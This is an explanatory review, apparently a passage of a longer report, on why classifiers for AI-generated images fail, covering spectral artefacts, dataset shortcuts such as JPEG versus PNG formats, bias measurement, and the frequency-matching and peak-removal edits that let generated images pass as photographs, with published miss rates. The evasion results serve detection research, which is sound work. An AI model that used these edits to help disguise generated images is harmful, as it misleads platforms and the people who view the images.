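Li and colleagues found extra power at the very end of the spectrum. The average spectrum of photographs kept falling up to the highest frequency they measured, while that of generated images fell to a minimum and then rose again. They measure the rise as

Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ)

where S is the power and ρ is the frequency, rescaled so that the highest is 1. The minimum is taken over the last part of the spectrum. Δ was zero for photographs. After a pass through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder it was 0.14, which means 38% more power at the end than at the lowest point. The upturn also appeared in generative adversarial networks, diffusion models and autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 60 weakened the end of the spectrum but didn't flatten the upturn.

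The proposed cause lies in the decoder's layers, which alternate between convolutions and activations. A convolution replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours. It can strengthen or weaken frequencies that are already present but can't create new ones. An activation applies the same curved function to every value separately, and this does create new frequencies. Squaring a wave, for example, produces one with twice the frequency:

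cos²(kt) = ½ + ½ cos(2kt)

More generally, if the activation is a polynomial of degree d and the input's highest frequency is M, the output's highest frequency is dM. After L such layers, a wave of frequency k can produce one of frequency dᴸk.

To test this, the researchers replaced every activation function in the trained autoencoder with one that returns its input unchanged. For photographs, Δ dropped from 0.14 to 0.00. When they restored the activation functions but set the network's weights at random, Δ was 0.06. Tests on eight other autoencoders and similar networks gave consistent results. So the upturn seems to occur only with activation functions and to reach its full size only after training.

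The evidence for the chain of rising frequencies is weaker. Removing the activations changes everything else the network does, so the upturn could disappear for some other reason. The proofs deal with a one-dimensional signal and leave out several parts of a real decoder, including upsampling. The paper also acknowledges that the learned convolutions may suppress the new frequencies instead of passing them on.

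The same image can have both missing and extra power. Suppose that a photograph's power falls from 2 to 1 over the last part of the spectrum, while a generated image's power falls from 1 to 0.5 and then rises to 0.69. The generated image has less power than the photograph throughout this range, yet its Δ is 0.14. The lack of sensor noise lowers the curve over a broad range, while upsampling and activations add power at particular frequencies. Which effect is larger depends on the generator. Li and colleagues show that some generators produce too much high-frequency power overall and others too little. A classifier that has learned from one generator that AI-generated images lack fine detail may therefore mistake another generator's images for photographs.

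### Training rewards whatever separates the classes

During training, a classifier receives a larger penalty for an image the less probability it gave to the correct label. The penalty is commonly the negative logarithm of that probability. This formula has no term for how the image was made.

In a training set, a file's compression history might predict the label 99% of the time, and a real trace of the generator 90% of the time. With well-calibrated probabilities, a classifier that used only the compression history would receive an average penalty of 0.06, while one that used only the generator's trace would receive 0.33. Training would therefore favour the compression history, although it has nothing to do with generation.

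Researchers call this shortcut learning. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) uses an established definition of shortcuts: rules that work on test data resembling the training data but fail on data from elsewhere. It gives the example of a model that has mostly seen cows on grass and doesn't recognise a cow on a beach. People can spot that mistake by looking at the pictures, but a classifier for AI-generated images has to rely on traces that people can't see, so they can't see its shortcuts either.

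Classifiers may also learn shortcuts early in training. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* that one classifier's average penalty fell to about 0.2 within roughly 100 training steps. They attribute the drop to shortcuts such as file type, image content and frequency differences. This evidence is indirect, because the penalty could also fall quickly if a real trace of the generator were easy to find. But when they added slight random noise to the classifier's internal features, the penalty fell more slowly and the classifier did better on generators it hadn't seen, which fits their explanation.

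By this standard, missing sensor noise can be a shortcut even though generators cause it, because an AI-generated image can have the right amount of fine noise. The next section describes what happens to classifiers when somebody corrects the spectrum.

### Differences that come from the dataset

Photographs usually enter a dataset as JPEG files, while researchers often save generated images as PNG, a format that keeps every pixel exactly. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest patterns. This removes high-frequency power and leaves a faint grid that repeats every eight pixels. The grid produces peaks in the spectrum at multiples of 1/8 cycles per pixel, the same frequencies at which a generator that enlarges by a factor of 8 produces peaks.

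In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) measured how much a difference in file format can inflate a classifier's score. They collected 169,751 product-review photographs from an online marketplace, which had stored them as WebP, and generated 16,776 fake ones, which they saved as JPEG. They scored classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect classifier would score 1 and guessing would score about 0.09 on this test set. Their best classifier scored 0.9999 on products that were not in its training data, but only 0.7254 after they converted the generated test images to WebP.

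The researchers ran the same test on five public classifiers to check whether the conversion had simply destroyed the generators' traces. Those classifiers' scores changed by at most 0.07, which suggests that the larger drop came from the training data. The check isn't decisive, because the five classifiers did poorly on this material from the start.

Converting the generated training images to WebP, the obvious fix, made the shortcut harder to detect. The retrained classifier scored 0.9976 on converted test images but missed 75% of generated images in their original format. Only the generated images had gone through the researchers' own converter, so the classifier had learned to recognise the traces that converter left.

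Putting the real and generated training images through the same final conversion raised the score on files in their original formats by 0.176 on average, in a comparison with three training runs for each combination of settings. The comparison also tested whether it helped to give the classifier hand-designed measurements of the frequency spectrum and fine noise. These measurements lowered the score by 0.036 when only the generated training images had been converted, but raised it by 0.036 when both classes had been.

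Even the best version was still somewhat sensitive to compression. When the researchers saved 3,000 test images in eight ways, 33% crossed the classifier's threshold in at least one saved copy. Among the generated images, 59% did.

Real and generated images can be compressed differently even when they are saved in the same format. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested existing classifiers on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces from StyleGAN, a generator from 2019. All 2,000 files were JPEGs. The researchers later checked 250 files from each class for their quantisation tables, which record in each file's header how coarsely JPEG rounded the image. All the real faces shared one table and all the generated faces shared another, so a program could have separated these files using only their headers. The numbers in the table added up to 1,483 for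 real faces and 375 for generated ones, so the real faces had lost much more detail.

The best classifier in that test had an AUC of 0.9961. It used only the pixels, but the rounding affects those too, and Singh and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the result depends on it. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, the same classifier did no better than chance. The screenshots may have lacked a compression cue that it relied on, or included images from unfamiliar generators, but the sample is too small and too different from the first to tell which.

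Some detectors perform about as well when the real and generated images share a file format. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested methods that compute a score with general-purpose models and never train on labelled real and generated images. They used 1,500 images from GenImage, a widely used benchmark in which the real images are JPEGs and the generated ones are PNGs. Saving all the images as high-quality JPEGs changed the overall AUCs by no more than 0.01. This makes sense, because methods that never train on the benchmark can't learn to use its format difference.

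The format difference distorted the measurements of robustness. With the original files, one method seemed to improve under strong compression, as its AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.762. When both classes started in the same format, the rise was half as large and came almost entirely from images from one old generator.

### Measuring a classifier's bias

Ricker and colleagues developed BIAS-ID to test whether an ordinary change to an image, such as compression, pushes a classifier towards answering "real" or "AI-generated". For an image x and a change T, the score shift is C(T(x)) − C(x), where C is the classifier's score between 0 for real and 1 for AI-generated. They average the shift separately over real and generated images.

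If compression only makes images harder to judge, scores for real images should rise towards 0.5 and scores for generated images should fall towards it, so the two average shifts should roughly cancel. If scores for both classes move in the same direction, the classifier is treating compression itself as evidence. The overall measure takes the absolute value of the sum of the two average shifts at each compression level, then averages these values over all levels. It ranges from 0 to 2.

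The researchers first deliberately built biased classifiers, using 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX. A classifier trained with random compression of both classes scored 0.05 on the overall measure. One trained with only the real images compressed scored 1.06, and compression pushed its answers towards "real". One trained with only the generated images compressed scored 0.88, and compression pushed its answers towards "AI-generated".

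They then tested six published classifiers on two pairs of datasets, altering the images by enlargement, reduction, rotation, conversion to greyscale and two kinds of compression. The table gives the results for JPEG compression on the main pair, which consists of 1,000 uncompressed photographs and generated images modelled on them.

| Classifier | Average shift, real images | Average shift, generated images | Overall measure |
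|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.05 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| RINE | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| UnivFD | +0.06 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| DRCT | +0.22 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| SPAI | +0.10 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| AIDE | −0.55 | −0.53 | 1.07 |

AIDE behaved much like the classifier that the researchers had biased on purpose. Before compression, it gave the real photographs an average score of 0.64, so it leaned towards calling them AI-generated. Compression at a JPEG quality of 90, which is barely visible, lowered the average to below 0.1 for real photographs and from 0.80 to 0.14 for generated images. Its developers had trained it on photographs from ImageNet and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. GenImage combines the same two sources, with the photographs as JPEGs and the generated images as PNGs, which would explain why AIDE tended to classify JPEG-compressed images as real.

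Resizing had similar effects. SPAI, which checks for frequency artefacts, gave the real photographs an average score of 0.12 at their normal size and 0.65 at double the width and height. Enlarging the photographs also raised their scores from UnivFD and DRCT. Each of the six classifiers was biased for at least one change.

The measure can't prove that unbalanced training data caused a shift. A classifier that detected only generators' traces would also shift towards "real" when compression hid those traces, because its scores for generated images would fall while its scores for real images stayed low. This could explain part of SPAI's result under compression, but not AIDE's, because AIDE's scores for real photographs fell just as far as its scores for generated images.

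### Why a high benchmark score doesn't settle the cause

A classifier may be responding to traces of generation, traces of processing, or accidents of the dataset. Traces of generation come from the steps that produced the image, such as upsampling. Traces of processing come from changes to the file, such as compression or resizing, and can appear in any image. An accident of the dataset is a link between processing and label that exists only because of how someone assembled the dataset.

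Generated images and photographs can carry each other's frequency traces. Corvi and colleagues found JPEG's eight-pixel grid in images that came straight from two diffusion models. The models had learned from bedroom photographs that were all compressed at the same quality, and they reproduced the grid. A photograph that has passed through an autoencoder carries a generator's trace, even though every object in it is real.

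Two classifiers can get the same benchmark score for different reasons. Suppose one recognises upsampling peaks and the other recognises the absence of JPEG compression. If the benchmark's photographs are JPEGs and its generated images are PNGs, both could get every answer right. Testing them on images kept out of training wouldn't separate them, because those images have the same difference in format. The marketplace classifier that scored 0.9999 had passed this kind of test.

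Compressing all the test images equally, the usual check of robustness, isn't enough either. Ricker and colleagues note that their two deliberately biased classifiers would have looked very similar in such a test, although compression had opposite effects on them. A test needs every combination of compressed and uncompressed images across the two classes to expose the difference. The same goes for image size and any other property that might differ between the classes, including those nobody has thought to check. A file's format can also hide earlier compression. The researchers left out images from one generator, Adobe's Firefly, because the files were labelled PNG but had previously been JPEGs.

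## What happens when a generated image's spectrum is matched to that of photographs?

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on an image's frequency spectrum with frequency matching, which changes a generated image's spectrum to resemble that of photographs while leaving the visible picture alone. If the altered image is then classified as real, the spectrum probably accounted for at least part of the earlier classification as generated. Someone who wants to avoid a label could use the same method.

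### What matching changes and what it leaves

Frequency matching compares two radial profiles, one from photographs and one from generated images. Where they differ, it strengthens or weakens the generated image's wave patterns until the gap closes. In this invented example, the generator produces too much fine detail:

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Power, photographs | Power, generated image | Power after matching |
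|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The matched image looks almost the same as the original. Shapes and shading depend mostly on the coarse patterns, which keep their strength. The fine patterns become weaker but keep their phase (the position of their light and dark stripes), so edges stay where they were. Halving a pattern's power reduces its magnitude by only 29%. If each ring holds four times as many patterns as the one before, the difference between the two images contains about 3.5% of the original's energy in these four bands, nearly all of it in the finest band.

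Li and colleagues found that other generators produce too little high-frequency power. Matching then has to amplify the fine detail already in the image, but it can't add texture that the generator never made.

Matching the profile also doesn't match the whole spectrum, because the profile records only the average power in each ring. Suppose a ring contains 100 patterns, each with a power of 1 in photographs. In a generated image, 96 of them have a power of 1 and four upsampling peaks have a power of 26, so the average is 2. Halving every power in the ring brings the average down to 1, as in photographs, but the four peaks are still 26 times as strong as the other 96 patterns. A classifier that uses the full two-dimensional spectrum can still detect this difference, although one that uses only the profile can't.

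### The first spectrum classifiers

*Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (Dzanic, Shah and Witherden, 2019) describes a classifier that used only two numbers from the top quarter of an image's frequency range: how strong the patterns were at the start of that range and how quickly they weakened from there. In photographs of faces, their strength at first fell roughly as 1/f⁴, where f is frequency. For four of the five generators studied, it fell more slowly than 1/f. With at most 100 training images from each source, the classifier was 99.2% accurate on uncompressed images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

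JPEG compression at a quality setting of 85 lowered the classifier's accuracy to 83.9%, because it made several generators' spectra resemble those of photographs. It did not hide images made by VQ-VAE2, a generator whose output already had very little fine detail. So the researchers rescaled the high frequencies of a VQ-VAE2 image to match those of a real photograph. The result looked the same as the original, and its two numbers fell well within the classifier's range for photographs. The researchers report similar results for other generators but give no miss rates, so they showed that matching can work but not how often it does.

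Changing a generator's upsampling can have the same effect without such editing. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, tested this on three generative adversarial networks (GANs). They replaced zero-filling in the last upsampling step with interpolation, which fills the gaps from neighbouring values, and retrained the generators without changing anything else in the design or the training objective. In 22 of the 24 modified versions, the spectrum fell off much as it did in photographs, and the images were of comparable quality.

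They then trained the classifier of Dzanic and colleagues on images from the original generators and tested it on images from the new versions. For faces of 128 × 128 pixels, it detected between 68% and nearly 100% of images from versions that kept zero-filling, but less than 0.5% from every version with interpolation, including the two whose spectra still didn't closely match those of photographs. The classifier had learned to recognize the pattern left by one kind of upsampling, so it classified images without that pattern as real.

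Results varied more for StarGAN, which alters existing photographs. One kind of interpolation reduced detection from 64% to zero, but another reduced it only to 52%. Chandrasegaran and colleagues needed only a few counterexamples to the belief that GANs can't reproduce the spectrum of photographs, and they don't claim that changing the last step always works. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) reports that interpolation biases a generator towards too little high-frequency content, so changing the last step may replace one difference from photographs with another that a new classifier could learn.

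Developers might change a generator's upsampling for ordinary engineering reasons, which could bring the spectrum of its images closer to that of photographs even if nobody is trying to evade detection. *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (2020) describes generators trained with an additional network that evaluates the spectrum. In tests on small images of faces, the average spectral profile of the generated images matched that of photographs almost perfectly. Some of the artefacts this removed were visible, so developers have a reason to remove them that is unrelated to labelling. A classifier that relies on such artefacts may therefore become less accurate as generators improve.

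### Twelve classifiers and one set of faces

The classifier of Dzanic and colleagues was easy to fool because it used only the part of the spectrum that matching corrects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested matching on a much wider range of classifiers in *Frequency Bias Matters*. They trained twelve classifiers on 20,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and 20,000 faces from ProGAN, a 2018 GAN, all at 128 × 128 pixels, then measured how many of 2,000 new ProGAN faces each classifier missed before and after matching. The matching method had no access to the classifiers.

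The table compares the miss rates with those for heavy JPEG compression, because images are compressed in ordinary use.

| Classifier | What it uses | Unaltered | Compressed | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Pixels | 0.08% | 54.15% | 90.10% |
| Xception | Pixels | 0.01% | 41.26% | 80.31% |
| GF | A learned "fingerprint" of the generator | 0.11% | 50.91% | 81.32% |
| DCT | Full spectrum | 0.06% | 43.00% | 87.06% |
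| 1d-SP | Radial profile only | 2.63% | 61.51% | 100.00% |
| SPSL | Pixels and phase | 0.06% | 33.85% | 64.51% |
| HiFi | Pixels and spectrum | 0.49% | 47.45% | 83.88% |
| AutoGAN | Simulated upsampling artefacts | 18.13% | 31.02% | 88.16% |
| DA | Pixels, with compressed and noisy training images | 0.03% | 3.63% | 72.11% |
| FLAP | Pixels, with disturbed spectra in training | 1.56% | 16.42% | 76.36% |
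| RSR | What is left after reconstructing the image | 0.01% | 10.66% | 67.21% |
| VLE | Features from a vision-language model | 0.00% | 30.19% | 33.09% |

Nine of the twelve missed less than 1% of the unaltered images, and eleven missed more than 60% of the matched ones. The average miss rate rose from 1.9% to 77%. (The paper prints averages of 4.93% and 75.96%, which don't follow from its figures for the individual classifiers.)

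The 100% for the classifier that uses only the radial profile is what one would expect. If matched images have the same profiles as photographs, the classifier must pass both at the same rate, so

miss rate = 1 − false alarm rate

A classifier that uses only the spectrum and rarely flags photographs will therefore miss nearly every matched image. Lowering its threshold doesn't help, because the classifier still flags equal shares of photographs and matched images. The other classifiers also use other differences between generated images and photographs, and their miss rates indicate roughly how much of those differences remains after matching.

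The last five classifiers in the table were designed to be more robust or to better recognise images from unfamiliar generators. They did fairly well on compressed images, with miss rates between 4% and 31%, though DA had been trained on such images. But four of the five missed more than two thirds of the matched images, so a good result on compressed images is weak evidence that a classifier will detect matched ones.

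The exception is VLE, which uses features from a model that learned to connect pictures with text. Those features were never trained to separate real from generated images, which probably made them less dependent on ProGAN's spectrum. VLE's miss rate was only three percentage points higher after matching than after compression. Missing 33% of these images would still be a serious problem for a platform, but the gap between 33% and 90% shows that the choice of features greatly affects the miss rate.

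Liu and colleagues attribute the misses to "frequency bias", in which a classifier overfits to the particular high-frequency difference in its training images and then fails on images with a different one. They tested this by removing high frequencies from both training and test images. Four classifiers became worse at recognising ProGAN images, as expected with less information, but two of them became much better at recognising altered images and images from another generator. In a second experiment, a small classifier improved on unfamiliar images for about six passes through the training data and then got worse. They take this as a sign that the classifier learned the fragile high-frequency cues late. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* instead places shortcut learning within roughly the first 100 training steps. Both could be right, because the two papers studied different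 classifiers and different kinds of shortcut, but the timing is weak evidence for either explanation.

A high miss rate doesn't prove that a classifier missed the images because their spectra resembled those of photographs. Blurring roughly doubled the gap between the average spectral profile of the ProGAN images and that of photographs, yet ResNet18 missed 55% of the blurred images. Blurring may have removed the trace that ResNet18 relies on. Matching reduced the gap by 95% and caused more misses than blurring for all twelve classifiers. The matched images also mixed with photographs in the internal features of the two classifiers that the researchers examined. The spectrum is therefore a plausible main cause of the misses after matching, though the method also changed other things.

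### How simple is it?

Liu and colleagues describe their approach as "simple to implement", and it is simple in that it needs no access to the classifier or the generator. But it has two stages, and only the first, which rescales the spectrum, resembles the invented example above. The second passes the image through a neural network trained to restore photographs, and corrects the pixels as well as the spectrum.

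Rescaling alone closed about three quarters of the gap between the profiles but left obvious artefacts. The network alone closed more of the gap but distorted colours and local textures. Only the combination made changes that people could not see. Those changes were equivalent to a typical error of about 3 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 6 for rescaling alone. The paper doesn't report miss rates for rescaling alone or the network alone, so we can't tell from the table above how often classifiers would miss images that had only been rescaled.

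The second stage also makes the cause harder to establish, because a network that rebuilds an image may remove traces unrelated to the profile. GANprintR, an older method that also passes generated images through a network trained on real ones, fooled all twelve classifiers less often and left the profile slightly further from that of photographs. So rebuilding alone doesn't explain the results, but the two networks differ in other ways.

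The researchers also trained their network on the same 20,000 real faces used to train the classifiers. Someone trying to evade a platform's classifier would not normally have its training photographs, and might match images to a somewhat different standard. Aligned, centred faces are unusually uniform, and the first stage relies on comparisons with similar-looking images. These are easier to find for a celebrity portrait than for a picture of a flooded high street.

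*Think Twice Before Detecting GAN-generated Fake Images from their Spectral Domain Imprints* (2022) provides the best evidence on the effect of the profile alone. Dong, Kumar and Liu corrected the profiles of finished images from eight generators and tested three classifiers that use the spectrum in different ways. In the table, "peaks and patterns" means that they also used one of two methods to suppress the artefacts that averaging over rings hides.

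| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, profile matched | Accuracy, profile matched and peaks and patterns suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 72–92% | 50–51% | 50–55% |
| Full spectrum, small network | 85–99% | 80–94% | 53–81% |
| Full spectrum, ResNet18 | 89–100% | 79–95% | 53–84% |

Matching the profile reduced the profile-only classifier to guessing, but the two classifiers that used the whole spectrum lost at most about 10 percentage points for any generator, as in the example with four peaks. Dong and colleagues had to alter the peaks as well to make these two much less accurate, and even then some generators' images remained fairly easy to recognise. A fourth classifier, which worked from pixels, also became less accurate, but was less affected. Dong and colleagues conclude that it too probably uses some frequency information.

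Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints*, reached a similar conclusion with mostly simpler edits. They tested four ways of removing a generator's typical pattern from the spectrum, against three classifiers and four GANs. An edit based on the average difference between real and generated spectra made one classifier miss 74% to 100% of generated images, but the other two never missed more than about 10%. Other edits fooled those two almost completely in some cases and not at all in others. The most sophisticated edit, which learned from examples which frequencies to change, was rarely the most effective.

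Wesselkamp and colleagues found no single edit that worked against every classifier, because each classifier used a different part of the pattern. Even on unedited images, their first classifier was less than 62% accurate for five of the eight combinations of generator and dataset, so some of its high miss rates are poor evidence that the edit worked. On the two combinations where it had been at least 95% accurate, the edit still produced miss rates of 74% and nearly 100%. Preliminary tests suggested that editing the spectrum works less well against classifiers that use pixels.

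Simple spectrum matching reliably defeats simple classifiers. Defeating a varied set of classifiers took either a trained network or an edit that happened to work against the particular classifier. This makes evasion harder for casual users, but one person can build such a tool for many others to use. Platforms also can't rely on evaders choosing the wrong edit, because anyone can try several.

The age of the generators limits these findings more than the difficulty of the method does. The spectrum of ProGAN's small faces differs strongly from that of photographs, so a classifier can do very well in training by relying almost entirely on the spectrum. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that GANs trained on the same images still leave spectral features of their own, whereas diffusion models largely reproduce the spectrum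 of their training data. Most of its similarity measures exceeded 0.95, where 1 means identical. The exceptions were measures of high-frequency detail, which many classifiers rely on.

The spectrum can still help identify images from recent generators. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) found strong peaks in the average spectra of every generator in a recently released collection. In *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) trained a classifier only on the spectra of photographs and of images from five generators, including Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3. It was 85.5% accurate, but they didn't test it on spectrum-matched images. They also say Dong and colleagues repeated the upsampling experiment on eight generators, but that study edited finished images and didn't change the generators. The miss rates for ProGAN faces show how badly a classifier can fail when it has learned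 the wrong cue, but they are not estimates of what a platform would miss today.

### Training on matched images

Whoever runs a classifier can also use frequency matching as a defence. Liu and colleagues tested three ways to do this. The first was to match about half of the training images, the second was to match every image both in training and in use, and the third was to combine the second with harder training examples. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on compressed and noisy images, a common way to improve robustness.

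The table shows the share of generated images that ResNet18, trained on ProGAN faces, then detected. StyleGAN is a generator whose images were not in its training data. TR-Net is a different method of evading detection, which uses a trained network to remove several kinds of trace from generated images.

| Training of ResNet18 | Matched ProGAN images | StyleGAN images | ProGAN images altered by TR-Net |
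|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.90% | 12.31% | 19.77% |
| With compressed and noisy images | 27.89% | 59.21% | 31.69% |
| With some matched images | 95.81% | 61.41% | 58.97% |
| Matching as preprocessing | 96.41% | 81.13% | 79.59% |
| Preprocessing and harder examples | 98.97% | 83.20% | 80.80% |

Retraining is a strong defense against the attack. It raised one classifier's detection rate for matched images from about 10% to about 96%, with no change to the classifier's design. Xception improved similarly. Preprocessing also helped with changes that were not in the training data. For example, it raised the detection rate for compressed images from 46% to 87%.

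If real and generated training images have the same distribution of spectral profiles after matching, the profile no longer helps a classifier predict the label, so the classifier learns to use the differences that remain. Some of these may be better evidence than the profile that an image was generated, as the results for StyleGAN suggest.

But the remaining differences are only the ones this matching method left behind, and a different method may remove them. In the table, the classifier trained on some matched images caught 96% of images altered in the way it had seen, but only 59% of those altered by TR-Net. On StyleGAN images, it did hardly better than the classifier trained on compressed and noisy images. Preprocessing narrowed the gap, but the classifier still missed about one in five images in both cases, compared with one in 28 of the matched ones.

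The tests were also easier than real use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defender had the exact method used to produce the matched images. Nobody adapted an attack to the retrained classifier. The "unseen" generator was trained on the same collection of celebrity faces as ProGAN and produced images of the same size, so it was a weak test of how the classifier handles unfamiliar generators.

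All these percentages cover generated images only. The paper gives no false alarm rates for any classifier, before or after the defence, though this is the figure that matters to someone whose photograph is wrongly labelled. A classifier that loses an easy cue has to rely on subtler ones, and it might catch more generated images partly by flagging more photographs.

Later work matches spectra when building the training set. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) starts with near-copies of real photographs produced by an autoencoder. These copies agreed closely with the originals pixel by pixel but still had noticeably more high-frequency content, so the method aligns the frequencies as well. The classifier then has to distinguish between paired images that share their subject and most of their spectrum. This removes several shortcuts at once and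 doesn't require knowing how somebody might disguise an image, but it can remove only the differences that researchers have thought to align.

A platform can therefore retrain its classifier after a new generator or a new kind of edit appears, provided that it notices the change and can obtain examples. Until then, it publishes the images without a label, and people see them that way. India's rule requires the check before publication, so retraining a month later is too late for the images uploaded in the meantime.

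## Do current classifiers still depend on such shortcuts?

The twelve classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested with matched spectra were all trained on images from one generator released in 2018. Developers have since changed the training data, partly to remove the shortcuts in older datasets.

Dual data alignment (DDA), a 2025 method, pairs photographs with frequency-aligned autoencoder copies. B-Free, also from 2025, instead pairs each photograph with a version that a diffusion model regenerated from it.

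Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, look for a classifier's weak spots and train on those. Their method, PROBE, adjusts a generator until the classifier passes its images as real. If the classifier gives an image the probability p of being AI-generated, the generator receives the penalty

−log(1 − p)

which is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.1 when p is 0.1. A second penalty keeps each image close to what the unadjusted generator would have made from the same prompt, because otherwise the pictures become implausible. The researchers then retrain the classifier with these images labelled as generated. On five benchmarks, this improved a standard network by 13.1 percentage points, while adding ordinary images from the same generator improved it by 4.6.

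The table gives the balanced accuracies that Cao and colleagues report for the strongest version of PROBE and its two closest rivals. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real images and the share of generated images that a classifier gets right, or 1 − (miss rate + false alarm rate)/2. GenImage contains images from older generators, Chameleon consists of images collected from the web, and FLUX is a more recent generator.

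| Classifier | Average of seven benchmarks | GenImage | Chameleon | FLUX images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 89.3% | 89.2% | 76.0% | 65.3% |
| DDA | 88.1% | 91.7% | 82.4% | 78.1% |
| PROBE | 93.9% | 96.8% | 86.6% | 66.8% |

These averages are far better than those of earlier classifiers, but a benchmark score doesn't show which traces a classifier uses. Researchers have to test that by changing one property of the images and keeping the others the same.

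### Removing the peaks

In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, published in October 2025, Mandelli and colleagues took 1,000 uncompressed images from each of eight generators, including Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and two versions of FLUX, and removed the periodic peaks that upsampling leaves in the spectrum. They started with seven deep classifiers but set aside two that, on average, identified less than 70% of the unaltered images as AI-generated.

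The table shows how many of the other five classifiers' original detections were lost when the researchers removed peaks at multiples of 1/16 cycles per pixel. It leaves out generators for which a classifier had caught less than 70% of the images before the removal. Corvi2023 is a classifier that Corvi and others published in 2023.

| Classifier | Average loss | Largest loss for one generator |
|---|---|---|
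| Corvi2023 | 51% | 98% (Midjourney) |
| B-Free | 26% | 83% (FLUX.1) |
| DE-FAKE | 9% | 16% (Midjourney) |
| A 2024 classifier by Mandelli's group | 6% | 47% (Midjourney) |
| RINE | 0% | 2% (FLUX.1 and SDXL) |

The results differ greatly between generators, which the averages don't show. Corvi2023 lost almost all its detections of Midjourney images but none of its detections of Leonardo AI images, and B-Free lost most of its detections for FLUX.1 but none for DALL·E 3. The same classifier apparently uses the peaks for some generators and other evidence for the rest.

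For comparison, Mandelli and colleagues built a simple test that measures only the power at the positions where peaks occur. With a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms on a separate set of photographs, it detected every image from FLUX 1.1 Pro and Leonardo AI but less than a third of those from Starry AI. When the researchers removed the peaks at multiples of 1/16, the version of the test that measures those positions lost 97% of its detections. So the removal worked, and most of the deep classifiers didn't depend on the peaks.

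One likely reason is that developers now train classifiers on JPEG-compressed images, in which photographs have peaks too.

Removing peaks is a much narrower test than matching the whole spectrum. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about a million wave patterns, and only 255 of them lie exactly at the peak positions. Even deleting a hundred patterns around each position would have changed less than 3% of the spectrum. The radial profile and most of the upturn at the highest frequencies would remain, and the sensor noise would still be missing. Matching the profile, by contrast, can leave the peaks in place.

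Removing the peaks also doesn't make the spectrum look like a photograph's, because photographs have some power at those positions and the altered images have almost none. These holes may themselves be a detectable trace. Removing peaks from photographs that had only passed through an autoencoder led B-Free to call 43% more of them AI-generated. If the holes raise a classifier's score in this way, they could hide part of the drop caused by losing the peaks.

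### Restoring the original pixels

Nebioglu and colleagues tested a broader trace that some AI editors leave across the whole image. Suppose someone uses an AI editor to add a stranded car to a real photograph of a high street (inpainting). An editor based on latent diffusion passes the whole photograph through its autoencoder, which slightly changes even the pixels far from the car. A classifier could flag the picture because of those changes without detecting anything about the car.

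To separate the two, the researchers restored the original pixels everywhere outside the edited region and left the AI-generated part unchanged. They did this for 30,000 photographs of faces, streets, rooms and everyday scenes, so each photograph had a matching ordinary edit and a version of that edit with its surroundings restored. All the images went through identical JPEG compression. Half of the edits covered less than about 4% of the picture, and three quarters covered no more than a fifth.

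Hive and Sightengine, in the table below, are commercial detection services, which the researchers tested on 1,000 images of each kind.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary edits | Accuracy, surroundings restored | Miss rate, ordinary edits | Miss rate, surroundings restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 91.4% | 54.8% | 16.6% | 89.8% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 13.8% | 88.0% |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 11.0% | 88.6% |
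| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 2.1% | 80.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 2.5% | 35.1% |

The classifiers' accuracy was near 50% because they passed nearly everything as real, including most of the edits, not because they were guessing. The figures imply that they still flagged fewer than 3% of the untouched photographs. Someone who checked only the flagged images would see little sign of the problem, because at least 88% of those images had been edited.

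B-Free did best overall, but it caught only 56% of the restored images whose edits covered up to a fifth of the picture, compared with 96.3% of the same edits before restoration. It was still detecting something in the edited regions. In Nebioglu and colleagues' own calculation, 56% is the share of edited images caught, and a classifier that flagged a random 2% of images would catch only 2% of the edited ones. Their description of the result as a collapse towards chance is therefore too harsh.

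The researchers then varied the ingredients of an edited image separately. The table shows how often Corvi2023 flagged each version.

| Image | Flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, with nothing generated | 91% |
| Ordinary edit | 89% |
| Edit with the original content put back inside the edited region | 88% |
| Edit with the original pixels put back outside the edited region | 11% |
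| Edit by RePaint, which works without an autoencoder | 10% |

Removing all the AI-generated content changed the result by one percentage point, while removing the autoencoder's effect on the surroundings changed it by 78 points. Much of that effect appears in the spectrum. A simple classifier that used only the radial profile of the unedited area's spectrum separated ordinary edits from photographs with an AUC of 0.941.

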